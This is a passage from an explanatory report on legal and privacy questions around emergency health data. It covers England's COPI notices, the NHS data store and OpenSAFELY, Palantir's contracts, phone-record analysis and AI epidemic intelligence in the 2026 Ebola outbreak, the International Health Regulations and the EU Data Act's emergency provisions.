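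CNIL has continued to object to cameras that guide decisions about individuals. ActuIA reports that CNIL found cameras estimating customers' ages in tobacco shops to be neither necessary nor proportionate. These cameras showed the shopkeeper a red or green light for each customer, much as the school cameras in Lisses showed staff a colour for each child.

In a new epidemic, an operator that wanted to count masks might be able to rely on the rules for statistics without waiting for a special decree. But those rules require that the sole purpose of the processing be to produce statistical results. A monthly figure for the health ministry would probably qualify. A live figure used to send staff to a particular platform would be harder to defend as purely statistical, and an alert about one unmasked passenger would not be statistical.

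## England: emergency access to patient records

In March 2020 ministers ordered hospitals, GPs and councils in England to share patients' confidential records for the COVID-19 response. Two systems relied on these orders but handled the records differently. The NHS COVID-19 data store copied records from many sources onto one platform, which used software from the American company Palantir. OpenSAFELY left GP records in the data centre that already held them, and researchers sent their code there.

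### What the notices changed

English doctors owe patients a duty of confidence that is separate from data protection law. A hospital usually needs consent or special approval to share identifiable records for anything other than the patient's own care. The Health Service (Control of Patient Information) Regulations 2002 make an exception for infectious diseases and other risks to public health. Regulation 3(3) permits certain bodies to use confidential records for these purposes, and regulation 3(4) lets the health secretary order them to do so.

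These orders became known as COPI notices, from the initials of the regulations. The first ones went to NHS England, to NHS Digital (which ran national data collections) and to a long list of health providers, GP practices, councils and government health agencies. As in South Korea, the power already existed in law, so ministers could act within days. The Korean statute lists the kinds of data officials can demand, whereas the English notices covered any "confidential patient information".

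According to NHS England's *NHS COVID-19 Data Store*, the notices set aside the duty of confidence. Data protection law still applied, and so did regulation 7, which lets only health professionals and people with an equivalent duty of confidentiality handle the records. The last general notice, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Coronavirus (COVID-19): notice under regulation 3(4)* (2022), required recipients to share only what was needed for a "COVID-19 purpose" and to keep a record of all the data they processed.

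Each notice had an end date, but the department could renew it with another letter, without a vote in parliament, whereas in Israel a Knesset committee could reject a renewal. The department extended the notices "multiple times", according to NHS Digital's *Control of patient information (COPI) notice*. The Health Research Authority's *COVID-19 COPI notice extended* (2021) reports a six-month renewal to cover the winter of 2021–22, which was followed by a final renewal of three months. The general notices expired on 30 June 2022, after 27 months.

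Organisations no longer had to send confidential records to NHS England, but regulation 3(3) still allowed them to, and NHS England continued to receive what it considered necessary. A narrower notice to GPs also continued. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Coronavirus (COVID-19): notification to organisations to share information* (2022) stated that recipients could show compliance by using OpenSAFELY. The department renewed this notice until April 2023 and then issued another.

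### Doubts about the legal basis

In spring 2020, four lawyers (Ryder, Craven and colleagues) questioned the notices in *COVID-19 & Tech responses*, a preliminary opinion for the Open Society Foundation. They relied on a 2008 case in which a judge remarked that the 2002 regulations cover only information generated within the NHS. Councils and government agencies were likely to hold patient information from elsewhere, but their notice did not mention this limit. If ministers wanted that information too, they had apparently exceeded the regulations, and if they did not, the recipients had no way of knowing. The judge's remark did not bind later courts because it was not part of the decision in that case, so it raised a serious doubt about the notices but did not settle whether they were lawful.

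Ryder and colleagues also concluded that the plans for the data store lacked the clarity that Article 5 of the GDPR requires. Neither the notices nor the accompanying directions provided for sharing data with private companies. The government had not clearly explained what the data was for, what each company would do with it or how patients could exercise their rights.

The government held that the notices gave NHS England its mandate and the GDPR's provisions on official authority and public health covered the rest. The UK government's launch announcement, *The power of data in a pandemic* (2020), described Palantir as a data processor that could not use the data for any wider purpose without NHS England's permission. This is a reasonable answer about the companies, because a processor works on its client's instructions and doesn't need its own legal power. It does not address the judge's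 remark about data from outside the NHS.

The complaint about purposes was harder to answer. According to the announcement, the NHS would use the data only for COVID-19. But even the last general notice defined COVID-19 purposes with a list that "includes but is not limited to" research, planning and understanding patients' access to care as "a direct or indirect result" of the disease. This definition excluded very little, because COVID-19 indirectly affected nearly everything the NHS did in 2020.

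### The data store

When the pandemic began, different parts of the NHS kept their own figures on beds, tests and calls to the 111 helpline, often in spreadsheets that quickly went out of date. The data store brought these sources together on Microsoft's cloud service. Palantir's Foundry software cleaned and joined the datasets, and NHS staff and contractors used the results to build models and dashboards. Officials could look up the number of free critical care beds nationally or at a single hospital.

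Much of the data concerned individuals. NHS England says the data was pseudonymised, meaning that a code replaced each patient's identity, and so "does not identify any individual". Under the GDPR, however, pseudonymised data is still personal data. Ryder and colleagues quote a Guardian report that the 111 records could include a caller's gender, postcode and symptoms, and the exact time the call ended. Someone who knew when a neighbour had called could perhaps identify that neighbour's record.

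According to Understanding Patient Data's *Data in the time of Covid 19* (2020), the NHS published the impact assessment and the suppliers' contracts only under threat of legal action, in June 2020, more than two months after the launch. It had also started Test and Trace without an impact assessment that spring.

Supporters of the data store make large claims for it. An article in HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, linked it to almost every operational decision of the pandemic, including where to send ventilators, which hospitals were running out of protective equipment and how to allocate vaccines. The article quotes Louis Mosley of Palantir, who was not a neutral source, but nobody seriously disputes that officials needed such information. NHS England's *The NHS COVID-19 Data Store* says that a central store would normally have taken years to create.

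### How OpenSAFELY worked

Researchers at Oxford and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine wanted to know who was most likely to die of COVID-19. They needed very detailed records on millions of people but did not want to copy those records to a new place. Working on behalf of NHS England, they built OpenSAFELY inside the data centre of The Phoenix Partnership (TPP), a company whose software holds the GP records of about 40 per cent of people in England. A study ran as follows:

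1. TPP's data centre held a pseudonymised version of the GP records.
2. Other bodies sent smaller datasets there, such as death registrations, with a matching code derived from each person's NHS number.
3. Researchers wrote their code outside the data centre and tested it on simulated patients.
4. The platform pulled in the code, reduced each patient's history to one row with the facts that the study needed, and ran the analysis.
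5. The team checked the totals by hand, in case a very small number could identify someone, and released only those totals. It also published the code.

Only two of the researchers could run code on the platform for the first study, and the system logged all activity. TPP still had to keep 24 million people's sensitive GP records secure, but no other organisation held a second copy of them.

The platform was also quick to build. NHS England quotes the developers as saying that they had built it 42 days after their first meeting. The University of Oxford says the first analysis came five weeks after the project began, presumably counting from a later date.

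### The first study of COVID-19 deaths

*OpenSAFELY* (Williamson, Walker and colleagues, 2020) covered all adults who were registered with a TPP practice on 1 February 2020, had at least a year of records, and had a known age, sex and level of deprivation. Of these 17,278,392 people, 10,926 had died with COVID-19 on their death certificate by 6 May, when follow-up ended. The paper reports hazard ratios, which compare the death rate in one group with the rate in another after allowing for other differences.

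| Group | Compared with | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 80 or over | Aged 50 to 59 | 20.60 |
| Organ transplant | No transplant | 3.53 |
| Diabetes with high blood sugar | No diabetes | 1.95 |
| Most deprived fifth | Least deprived fifth | 1.79 |
| Men | Women | 1.59 |
| Black | White | 1.48 |
| South Asian | White | 1.45 |

Before the full adjustment, the ratio was 1.88 for Black people and 1.69 for South Asian people. Existing illness, deprivation and the other recorded factors therefore explained less than half of the extra risk. The researchers called for better protection for these groups. The ratios combine the risk of catching the virus with the risk of dying from it, so we cannot tell from them which was higher. London, where the epidemic started early, was under-represented because only 17 per cent of its practices were in the data.

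Current smokers appeared to be 11 per cent less likely to die, largely because the model adjusted for lung disease, which smoking can cause. This result could easily have misled people. The apparent protection disappeared when the researchers adjusted only for age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity. Because the code was public, outsiders could check modelling choices such as the adjustment for lung disease.

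The study's size also needs justifying, since data minimisation would favour a sample. A random tenth of the records would have included about 1,090 deaths, enough to measure the effect of age or sex. But only 69 people with organ transplants died in the whole study, so a tenth would have included about seven of those deaths, too few for a useful estimate. The government was advising people with conditions like this to stay at home at all times, and it needed to know whether it had chosen the right conditions. For these rare conditions, a study of millions of people was probably necessary.

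### Whether pooling was necessary

OpenSAFELY is good evidence that researchers could link GP records to deaths without first moving the GP records to a central platform. It is weaker evidence about whether the data store needed to centralise data, because officials deciding where to send ventilators needed current figures from every hospital. Two companies, TPP and EMIS, held most of England's GP records, but hospital data was scattered across many organisations and formats, so sending code to each organisation would have been much harder.

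A hospital can report how many beds and ventilators are free without reporting who is using the rest, so much of the data store's most valuable work may have needed only totals. The case for pooling individual records is stronger for tasks such as forecasting demand, where analysts might want to follow people from a 111 call to a test and then to a hospital bed. Even for these tasks, the NHS would have had to show that totals by area and age group would not be enough.

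Speed was a good reason to pool data at first. NHS England expected to have a dashboard ready within days of its announcement in March 2020, several weeks before OpenSAFELY produced anything. By December that reason was weaker. According to the Bennett Institute's *Essential infrastructure* (2026), an account by OpenSAFELY's makers, the team had live dashboards of vaccine uptake nine days after the first patient was vaccinated. OpenSAFELY's design could evidently support day-to-day management as well as research. The NHS signed a longer contract for the data store in December, which would have been a good time to review which records still had to be there.

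OpenSAFELY relied on the same notices as the data store, because GPs still needed authority to let anyone analyse confidential records. Its design reduced the intrusion, which helps at the necessity and balancing steps, but an unlawful notice would have undermined the legal basis for both systems.

### From a £1 contract to the Federated Data Platform

Palantir's first contract, in March 2020, cost the NHS £1. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Data giant given ‘emergency’ Covid contract had been wooing NHS for months* (2021) found that the company had been trying to sell its services to NHS leaders since summer 2019. A price of £1 makes little commercial sense unless the supplier expects paid work later. In December 2020, the NHS awarded Palantir a two-year contract worth £23 million through a purchasing framework that does not require a published tender.

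The campaign group Foxglove and the news site openDemocracy went to court over Palantir's contract. In Digital Health's *Palantir’s contract ‘won’t be extended without public consultation’* (2021), they said the government had conceded that it would consult the public before giving Palantir a long-term role. There would also be an impact assessment before any extension. An NHS spokesperson told ITPro that the claimants had dropped a "completely spurious claim" because they had no case. There was no judgment, so the lawsuit did not establish whether the contract was lawful.

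The NHS had promised to close the data store once the outbreak was contained, but Palantir's role grew. In November 2023 NHS England chose a consortium led by the company to provide the Federated Data Platform, in a deal worth up to £330 million over seven years. In a briefing for MPs, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, Powell (2026) describes the platform as a layer of software over existing datasets. Each hospital trust and regional board has its own version and controls the data in it, and NHS England runs a national one. The main uses are routine, such as scheduling operations and managing waiting lists.

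NHS England notes that it held a competition for this contract, which was not an emergency one. Palantir had by then run a national NHS platform for more than three years, which presumably helped its bid. The contract allowed ministers to end it in March 2027, and in 2026 two parliamentary committees urged them to do so. One of them, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, argued in *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) that other companies could do the work and that relying on a few American suppliers left public services vulnerable.

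On 16 November, the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir's NHS contract would be extended until 2029 (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). The government will start looking for a new supplier in the second half of 2027 and expects this to take 18 months. Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid again.

Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that an official review found changing suppliers within four months would be too disruptive. Foxglove's Hegarty (2026), in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, replied that the contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after termination. If so, ministers could have ended the contract in March 2027, spent 18 months choosing a successor and still had about six months for the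 changeover. Palantir would have left at about the same time as under the two-year extension, but it would have been in a weaker position because its contract had already been terminated.

The supplier became hard to replace, but the emergency only partly explains why. In April 2026, with the break clause less than a year away, a minister confirmed that all providers were expected to join the platform and start using its main products by 2028/29 (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*, 2026). Every hospital that joins makes a change of supplier more disruptive. OpenSAFELY also depends on private companies to host its data, though its code is open and GPs were using those companies' systems before the pandemic.

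The NHS's best argument for keeping the platform is that it helps patients. Koopman (2026), in *NHS data counters claims that £330m Palantir deal has led to "no improvement"*, reports NHS data showing that a hospital tool cut delays by up to 28 per cent. Foxglove's analysis found that a third of trusts using the tools were carrying out fewer operations than before. The 28 per cent figure is a maximum, so it is weak evidence about the typical hospital, and the fall in operations may be due to staffing or strikes. Imperial College London is leading an independent review, but its final report is due in 2029, probably too late to influence the choice of the next supplier.

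Public mistrust may also lead more people to opt out of data sharing. In June 2026 a minister apologised to MPs because NHS England had wrongly described who could see identifiable records on the platform, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026). *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September Frith linked this mistrust to roughly 60,000 more people opting out in four months. That is a small fraction of England's population, but if the trend continues, researchers in the next epidemic may have less complete records.

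### The emergency condition in the 2025 Act

Parliament has since written an emergency condition into data protection law, mainly for organisations outside government. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a list of "recognised legitimate interests" to the UK's version of the GDPR, including responding to an emergency. The Act defines an emergency by reference to the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, whose definition includes events that threaten serious damage to human welfare through illness or loss of life. This would cover a serious epidemic, even if nobody had formally declared an emergency.

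Companies and charities could already use personal data without consent for a legitimate interest, but they had to weigh that interest against the rights and interests of the people concerned. The Act removes this balancing step for the listed purposes. They must still show that using the data is necessary, and duties such as data minimisation still apply.

Public authorities cannot rely on the condition when they carry out their official tasks, so NHS England could not have used it for the data store. The condition also does not lift the duty of confidence, so confidential patient records remain subject to the 2002 regulations. Anyone using health data still needs a separate justification under Article 9. The condition is more useful to an organisation such as a supermarket that wants to search its loyalty-card records and warn customers who visited a shop during an outbreak. The supermarket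 would have to show that it needed the records to do this, but would not have to show that the warning justified the intrusion on customers' privacy.

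## Ebola: from phone records in 2014 to AI outbreak detection in 2026

English researchers who urgently needed patient records could rely on a regulation from 2002. The Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 killed more than 11,000 people in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, where data laws were much weaker than in England and few officials could apply them. Scientists there wanted phone records, but people disagreed over whether they should get them. The argument resumed in 2026, when Ebola spread through the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC).

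### The dispute over call records

Whenever a customer calls or sends a text, the phone company makes a call detail record, mainly for billing. The record includes the time and the mast that carried the call or text, so a series of records shows roughly where the phone has been.

Amy Wesolowski, Caroline Buckee and colleagues argued for using these records in a 2014 commentary in PLOS Currents. They had no current records from the three countries, so they estimated travel there from censuses and older phone data for other African countries. With up-to-date records, they argued, health agencies could predict where infected travellers were likely to go and prepare those places. The predictions would require only counts of journeys, not names. They acknowledged that people might travel differently during an epidemic. Their co-author Linus Bengtsson had helped found Flowminder, a Swedish non-profit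 that had used phone data to estimate where people went after Haiti's 2010 earthquake.

Sean McDonald, a lawyer who ran the messaging company FrontlineSMS, attacked the release of phone records in a 2016 paper, *Ebola: A Big Data Disaster*, which used Liberia as its main case. Customers had not agreed to share their records, and McDonald argued that releasing them without a clear legal power probably broke the law. He considered people's property rights in the data as well as their privacy. He also thought the benefit was largely unproven. Ebola spreads through contact with body fluids, and data from phone masts cannot show that contact. In his view, aid organisations were experimenting on people during a disaster.

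McDonald's point about body fluids is a strong argument against using masts to trace individual contacts, since one mast may serve several villages. It is a much weaker argument against forecasting, which only requires knowing how many people travel from one town to another. He was right that nobody had shown such forecasts helped against Ebola. But his legal objection would apply even if the forecasts worked, because a company needs a lawful basis for releasing its customers' records.

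### The 2026 outbreak

*Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) reports that the first patient with documented symptoms fell ill on 24 April 2026. The patient was probably a volunteer health worker in Bunia, in Ituri province. The virus had already been spreading unnoticed by then. On 5 May WHO learned of unexplained deaths in Mongbwalu, where four health workers had died within four days.

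*The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* reports that the laboratory in Bunia tested for the Zaire species of Ebola virus and got a negative result. The cause was Bundibugyo, a rarer species with no licensed vaccine or treatment. The national laboratory in Kinshasa identified it on 14 May with a broader test, and the government declared an outbreak the next day.

The DRC passed 1,000 confirmed cases within 40 days of the declaration, compared with about 235 days in the 2018 outbreak (Walsh, *Mobile Phone Data Helps Track the Ebola Outbreak in the DRC*, 2026). By 2 December there were 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths in eight provinces (WHO, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). Uganda had 20 cases and ended its outbreak by August.

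Health workers in the DRC use digital tools at nearly every stage of the Ebola response. In ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026), Etien Luc Koua of WHO's African office describes software that scans public reports, a phone-based platform that sorts alerts from communities and clinics, and a shared database where officials can see new laboratory results the same day. Tracers use DHIS2 Tracker on tablets and phones to record patients' contacts.

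The DRC's general data law is its Digital Code of 2023, which regulates the use of personal data, gives health data extra protection and provides for a data protection authority. More than a year after adopting the code, the government had still not set up the authority. The DRC is also a party to the ICCPR, so any interference with privacy there must be lawful, necessary and proportionate.

### How software finds an outbreak in the news

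Epidemic intelligence means scanning news, reports and health data for signs of an outbreak. WHO's main system is called Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS). The process runs roughly as follows:

1. **Collection.** Software gathers items from thousands of public sources a day, including news sites, social media and, in some countries, local radio.
2. **Filtering and translation.** It groups duplicates, translates reports and labels them by place, disease or symptom. It also has to discard irrelevant items, such as a story about "election fever".
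3. **Human review.** Analysts read what remains and compare it with other information, such as the weekly disease figures from clinics.
4. **Verification.** Health officials call the clinic or send a team to take samples. WHO can ask a government to verify a report, and the government must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours.

AI is most useful in the first two steps, where there is far too much text for people to read. According to allAfrica's *WHO Pandemic Hub Sets Ambitious Goal to Detect New Outbreaks* (2026), more than 125 countries use EIOS. Koua says they include 44 of the 47 countries in WHO's African region.

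Scanning public sources such as local radio also makes WHO less dependent on governments, which may be more reluctant than a radio station to report outbreaks. After Botswana and South Africa identified the Omicron variant in 2021, other countries banned travel from all of southern Africa. Think Global Health's *Could Economic Incentives Encourage Faster Outbreak Reporting?* argues that when reporting an outbreak is this expensive, concealing it becomes economically rational.

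A false signal from EIOS usually does little harm. Officials may waste a phone call or a day's drive, whereas a false alert from Israel's phone tracking confined someone to their home. Missed outbreaks are a bigger problem. A village with no reporter and no phone signal produces little text for the software to find. *From Knowledge to Legitimacy* (Mitra, Sumona and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about incomplete health data, which can hide certain places and groups. It also found that most research on AI surveillance measures how algorithms perform in ideal conditions, and little of it examines whether health improves.

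### From seven days to two

Koua credits epidemic intelligence with cutting the time needed to detect an outbreak from seven days to two. No published study appears to define the start and end points used in this comparison or the outbreaks it covers. Without those definitions, nobody outside WHO can check it.

The choice of dates makes a large difference, as the Bundibugyo outbreak shows:

| From | To | Days |
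|---|---|---|
| First documented symptoms (24 April) | Alert to WHO (5 May) | 11 |
| Alert to WHO (5 May) | Laboratory identification (14 May) | 9 |
| First documented symptoms (24 April) | Laboratory identification (14 May) | 20 |

The true delay was longer, since the virus was spreading before 24 April. None of these intervals is close to two days, but that doesn't disprove Koua's figure. It may be an average across many outbreaks, most of them easier to recognise. It may also measure only the time between a report appearing and an analyst noticing it, the part scanning software can most obviously shorten. Even then, comparing earlier and later years would not separate the software's effect from that of better laboratories or more staff.

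Faster scanning would have helped only partly in Ituri. Even if software had detected the deaths in Mongbwalu several days sooner, the samples could still have gone first to a laboratory whose test missed this species of Ebola virus.

In October 2026, WHO's Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence in Berlin adopted the more ambitious goal that every country should be able, by 2030, to detect and understand a new threat within 24 hours of its appearance (WHO, 2026). For Ebola, the 24 hours could start from the first suspicious cluster of deaths, but not from the first infection, because people usually have no symptoms for at least two days and sometimes for three weeks. "Understand" presumably includes identifying the virus, which took nine days from the alert in May. The hub's programme to strengthen genetic sequencing may therefore matter as much as its AI.

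A goal this strict could also distort the necessity step. A ministry whose stated purpose is to detect outbreaks within 24 hours can argue that public reports are too slow and that it needs live access to clinic records or phone locations. To justify that access, it would have to show how many infections the extra speed prevents.

### When a signal becomes a list of names

Personal data can enter at the first step, because a newspaper may name a nurse who has died and a social media post comes from someone's account. Analysts rarely need these details. "Four health workers have died in Mongbwalu" is enough to justify a call, so the software could remove names before anyone reads the report. People in the town could still identify the dead, but the names would stay out of a searchable international database.

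Verification is much more intrusive. A local team interviews the patient, lists the people the patient has touched or cared for, and enters them in DHIS2 Tracker. Tracers then normally check each contact for 21 days, the longest usual incubation period. The database shows who may be carrying a feared disease and where to find them. A mistake can lead to someone losing their work or being avoided by their neighbours, and a leak could be dangerous in a region with armed groups.

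Officials need a legal power to keep the list of exposed people, even though the original report was public, and rules on who can see the list and when they must delete it. Necessity is easier to show, because nobody has found a way to monitor exposed people without knowing who they are. Cannataci made much the same argument for manual tracing during COVID-19.

Better software for these lists can help only with the people on them. In August 2026, more than 70 per cent of new cases came from outside the lists of known contacts, according to CIDRAP's *WHO, Africa CDC urge scale-up of efforts to contain Ebola outbreak*, so even perfect monitoring of everyone listed would have found less than 30 per cent of new cases. Tracers also did not reach everyone on the lists. In the eight weeks to early December, weekly follow-up rates were between 79 and 84 per cent, below the 95 per cent target. WHO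 attributes the shortfall to insecurity, poor phone coverage, fear and other obstacles. Arab News' *Exhausted health workers in Congo struggle to keep up* (2026) describes one team investigating dozens of alerts a day.

Jean Kaseya, who heads the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, argues that people must be able to seek care without fear. People who worry about who will see the contact list may name fewer contacts, just as some visitors to Seoul's nightclubs gave false names. Strict limits on access to the list might therefore help tracers find more people. Nobody appears to have tested this in Ituri, and mistrust there has other causes that a privacy rule will not remove.

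### Phone records again, this time as maps

Flowminder also returned to Ebola work in 2026, using records that Vodacom, the DRC's largest phone operator, provides for free. Walsh calls this the first use of the method in an Ebola response. The 2014 researchers had similar plans but lacked current records from the affected countries.

Flowminder's *DRC Ebola mobility* (2026) describes the safeguards for its analysis of call records. The analysis runs inside Vodacom's secure systems, and no individual-level data leaves the company. Flowminder identified phones that had been in three outbreak zones between 3 and 23 April and measured where they went next. It published only percentages for whole health zones, the districts the DRC uses to organise healthcare.

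This answers much of McDonald's complaint about privacy, but data protection law still applies to the project. Learning where a phone went next requires following it over time. Flowminder calls the records anonymised, but the European Data Protection Board warned in 2020 that one person's movements over a significant period cannot be fully anonymised. The records inside Vodacom are probably better described as pseudonymised, and the published percentages as anonymous. The French court that ruled on police drones treated blurring images as one step in processing personal data, and the same reasoning would apply to adding up phone records.

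The evidence of benefit is better than in 2014. Walsh reports that all ten destinations with the largest flows of travellers had confirmed cases by the end of June. However, some may already have had cases when Flowminder published its analysis in early June. The virus had reached 33 health zones by 24 June, according to *Donor dependency and pandemic readiness*, so a list of ten destinations could not have covered most of them.

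Flowminder's later warning about Kisangani is more persuasive. On 29 June it identified the large city, which had no confirmed cases, as at relatively high risk. Kisangani registered its first case shortly afterwards, according to Flowminder's *Population movements from the Tshopo health zones* (2026). But the city is a well-known transport hub, and an epidemiologist might have made the same prediction from a road map. The warning also helps only if officials act on it, for instance by sending tests and protective equipment before the first patient arrives.

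Gavi's *Could mobile phone data help predict where Ebola will spread next?* describes the best evidence on necessity, a study in *Science* by Dav Ebengo of the national laboratory and colleagues. They found that phone data from March, before anyone had recognised the outbreak, strongly predicted which health zones later reported infections. But publicly available travel times also identified places at risk "with considerable accuracy".

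Using millions of people's phone records is hard to justify as necessary if a table of travel times works nearly as well. Phone data could still be necessary if it finds distant places that the table misses. Reuters' *Health officials turn to mobile-phone data to track Ebola spread in Congo* (2026) mentions travel patterns linked to mining, and mines can attract workers from far away. Necessity therefore depends on how many affected zones the phone data flagged in time and the travel times did not.

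The usefulness of the March data also suggests a less intrusive way to prepare. Operators could produce tables of journeys between health zones every few months, under rules that parliament debates outside an emergency, and delete the underlying records on their normal schedule. Health officials would then have a map of usual travel on the first day of an outbreak without asking for emergency access. If fighting displaced many people, as it often does in eastern DRC, the tables would become unreliable and officials could ask for newer data for that reason.

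### What the International Health Regulations require

The International Health Regulations are the main treaty on the international spread of disease. Article 45 deals with personal data. When a state receives health information about an identifiable person from another state or from WHO under the Regulations, it must keep it confidential and process it anonymously, as its national law requires. It may disclose and use personal data where this is essential for assessing and managing a public health risk. The data must then be:

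- processed fairly and lawfully, and not used in a way incompatible with that purpose
- adequate, relevant and not excessive
- accurate and, where necessary, up to date
- kept no longer than necessary.

People can also ask WHO for the data it holds about them and, when necessary, have it corrected.

These rules resemble the GDPR's principles but are much harder to enforce, partly because no international data regulator exists to hear complaints. The confidentiality duty concerns information that crosses borders, so it does not obviously cover a contact list that stays in Bunia. Article 45 also repeatedly defers to national law, which is little help where that law is vague or nobody applies it.

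The Regulations contain a version of the necessity test too. Under Article 43, a state that goes beyond WHO's advice may not choose a measure more intrusive to people than reasonably available alternatives that would give the appropriate level of health protection. But Villarreal (2023), in *International Law and Digital Disease Surveillance in Pandemics*, points out that no binding international rule covers how to conduct contact tracing, digital or otherwise. WHO can recommend tracing, but states do not have to follow its recommendations, though Villarreal adds that these can still be used to judge a government's actions.

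On 1 June 2024, WHO's members adopted amendments to the Regulations that took effect on 19 September 2025. The amendments created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each state to designate an authority to coordinate how it applies the Regulations. They also set up a committee of states to support implementation, which does not hear complaints from individuals. They did not change the substance of Article 45 and added no specific rules for AI or contact-tracing software.

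A state could avoid the amendments by notifying WHO in time that it rejected them or had reservations. The United States and Italy rejected them in July 2025, and Israel's health minister announced that Israel would do the same. A few other governments also objected or needed more time for parliamentary approval. Italy rejected the amendments even though the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/1129* (2025) had invited all member states to accept them without reservations, as far as they concerned matters covered by common EU rules.

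Rejecting the amendments makes little practical difference for personal data. A state that rejects them remains bound by the earlier text, which has the same basic protections in Article 45, so the DRC must comply with those protections either way.

### Who checks necessity without a working regulator

In Norway, a regulator made the health institute explain why it needed GPS data. In the DRC, someone other than a regulator may have to require such an explanation, and each candidate for that role has an obvious weakness.

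Vodacom controls the records and can refuse to run an analysis. But it depends on the government for its licence, so it is an unreliable check on officials. Courts can intervene only if someone knows enough to sue. A Congolese citizen can complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, normally after trying the national courts, but a decision would probably come long after the outbreak. WHO accepted the UN's joint statement on data protection in 2020, but is legally immune from most national enforcement.

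Sweden's data protection regulator might have a role, because Flowminder is Swedish and the GDPR covers processing by organisations established in the EU even when it takes place elsewhere. If Flowminder's staff direct work on individual call records inside Vodacom, the regulator could arguably examine that work. But it would be odd for people in Ituri to depend on a regulator in Stockholm they have never heard of, and it could not supervise the Congolese health ministry.

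A more practical option would be to use WHO's existing reviews. WHO reviewed the emergency in August and November 2026, and updated its recommendations after the second review. At each review, its advisers could also examine what data the main tools use, what they have found and whether a simpler method would have found it. The DRC could ignore the advice, but donors who pay for the response could make their money conditional on a published answer. This would give foreign funders even more influence over a Congolese health programme, so the arrangement should be a temporary substitute for a national authority.

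Mitra and colleagues treat privacy protection and clear responsibility as part of a health system's readiness for AI, along with data and equipment. By that standard, funding for a new surveillance system should also cover the people who supervise it. In the United States, physicians Terry Adirim and Amy Molten similarly warn that health agencies are adopting AI tools without adequate vetting, according to CIDRAP's *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems*. They emphasise the risks to marginalised groups and raise questions about consent and privacy when AI tools use commercial data such as location tracking.

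Aggregate data needs less supervision because it is much harder to use against an individual, but it can still harm a community. If a map marks a mining town as a likely source of Ebola, neighbouring districts may close the road or turn away the town's residents, the great majority of whom are healthy. Nobody in the town can correct the map the way a person can correct a medical record. Detailed maps of where people flee could also interest armed groups, so publishers should consider delaying or blurring some of them.

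Publishing data lets outsiders check whether it was useful, which is a large advantage where regulators are weak. Flowminder's *Population movements to and from affected health zones* (2026) makes its aggregated data available on the Humanitarian Data Exchange, a public website. Any epidemiologist can compare the forecasts with later cases and with travel times to find out whether the phone records added anything. Outsiders cannot do this for DHIS2 Tracker, because its contact lists have to stay secret. The health ministry could publish totals, such as how many contacts tracers listed and how many later fell ill, but someone independent would still have to check who opened the records and whether officials deleted them on time.

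## The European Union: emergency clauses for data and AI

Unlike the DRC, the European Union has data regulators, and it has tried to settle some of the arguments about emergency powers before the next emergency. The Data Act lets authorities demand data from companies in a public emergency, and the AI Act lets them use some AI systems before their assessment is complete. A health ministry might well use both laws in the first week of an outbreak, although neither is mainly about epidemics.

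### Which data an authority can demand

Chapter V of the Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it lets national, regional and local authorities, the European Commission, the European Central Bank and EU agencies demand data from almost any company. They can demand only data that the company already controls, so they cannot make a carmaker, for example, start recording something new.

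In a public emergency, an authority can demand the data it needs to respond, including personal data as a last resort. At other times it can demand only non-personal data, and only for a specific public task that a law already gives it, such as producing official statistics. In those cases, it must first try every other way of getting the data, including offering to buy it at market rates.

A public emergency is an exceptional situation, limited in time, that harms people in the EU or in at least part of a member state. It must carry a risk of serious and lasting effects on living conditions or the economy, and it must have been officially determined or declared under EU or national procedures. The definition gives a public health emergency as an example, so lawyers would not have to argue, as they did in Israel, about whether a disease is a matter of national security.

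Officials can use the power only after an emergency has been declared. This prevents them from acting on a rumour, but it also means they cannot use the power in the days before anyone recognises the outbreak. The Act sets no maximum length for an emergency, so a government can keep the power by renewing its declaration, although each request must still show a need that is limited in time.

### What a request has to prove

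The authority must make its request in writing and in plain language. It has to:

- specify the data and explain why it chose this company
- show that it needs the data and cannot get it in time by other means
- explain the purpose, how long it will use the data and who else will receive it
- cite the legal provision that gives it the task
- state, if possible, when everyone who holds the data will erase it
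- describe the safeguards for any personal data.

The volume and detail of the data must also be proportionate to the need. These requirements cover most of the proportionality test, but suitability gets the least attention. Chapter V requires the authority to explain how it will use the data but does not require it to report afterwards whether the data helped.

An authority must first ask for non-personal data. If it can show that this is not enough, it may ask for personal data in pseudonymised form, and must then notify the data protection regulator but does not need its approval. The company must anonymise the data unless the request requires personal data, in which case the company must pseudonymise it. The GDPR applies throughout and overrides the Data Act if the two conflict. By the same reasoning as in the French drone rulings, the GDPR also covers the company's own work in removing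 names.

A company that receives a request must deliver the data without undue delay. In an emergency it has five working days to refuse or ask for changes, compared with 30 in other cases. It can refuse if it does not control the data, if the request is defective, or if another authority has already made a similar request for the same purpose and has not reported erasing the data. A national authority settles disputes and has no deadline for doing so. If the company is in another member state, that country's authority must examine the request first and can reject it. Many member states would have to request a large carmaker's data from another country, and this examination could easily take longer than the five days.

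Part of the balancing step is already settled in the Act's preamble, which states that in a public emergency the public interest outweighs a company's interest in controlling its data. Larger companies must therefore provide the data free of charge, though they can ask for a public acknowledgement. This is reasonable for a carmaker, which loses little by sharing a table of journeys, but the drivers' interests still have to be weighed. The company can refuse or complain, while the drivers have no part in the procedure and must rely on their GDPR rights.

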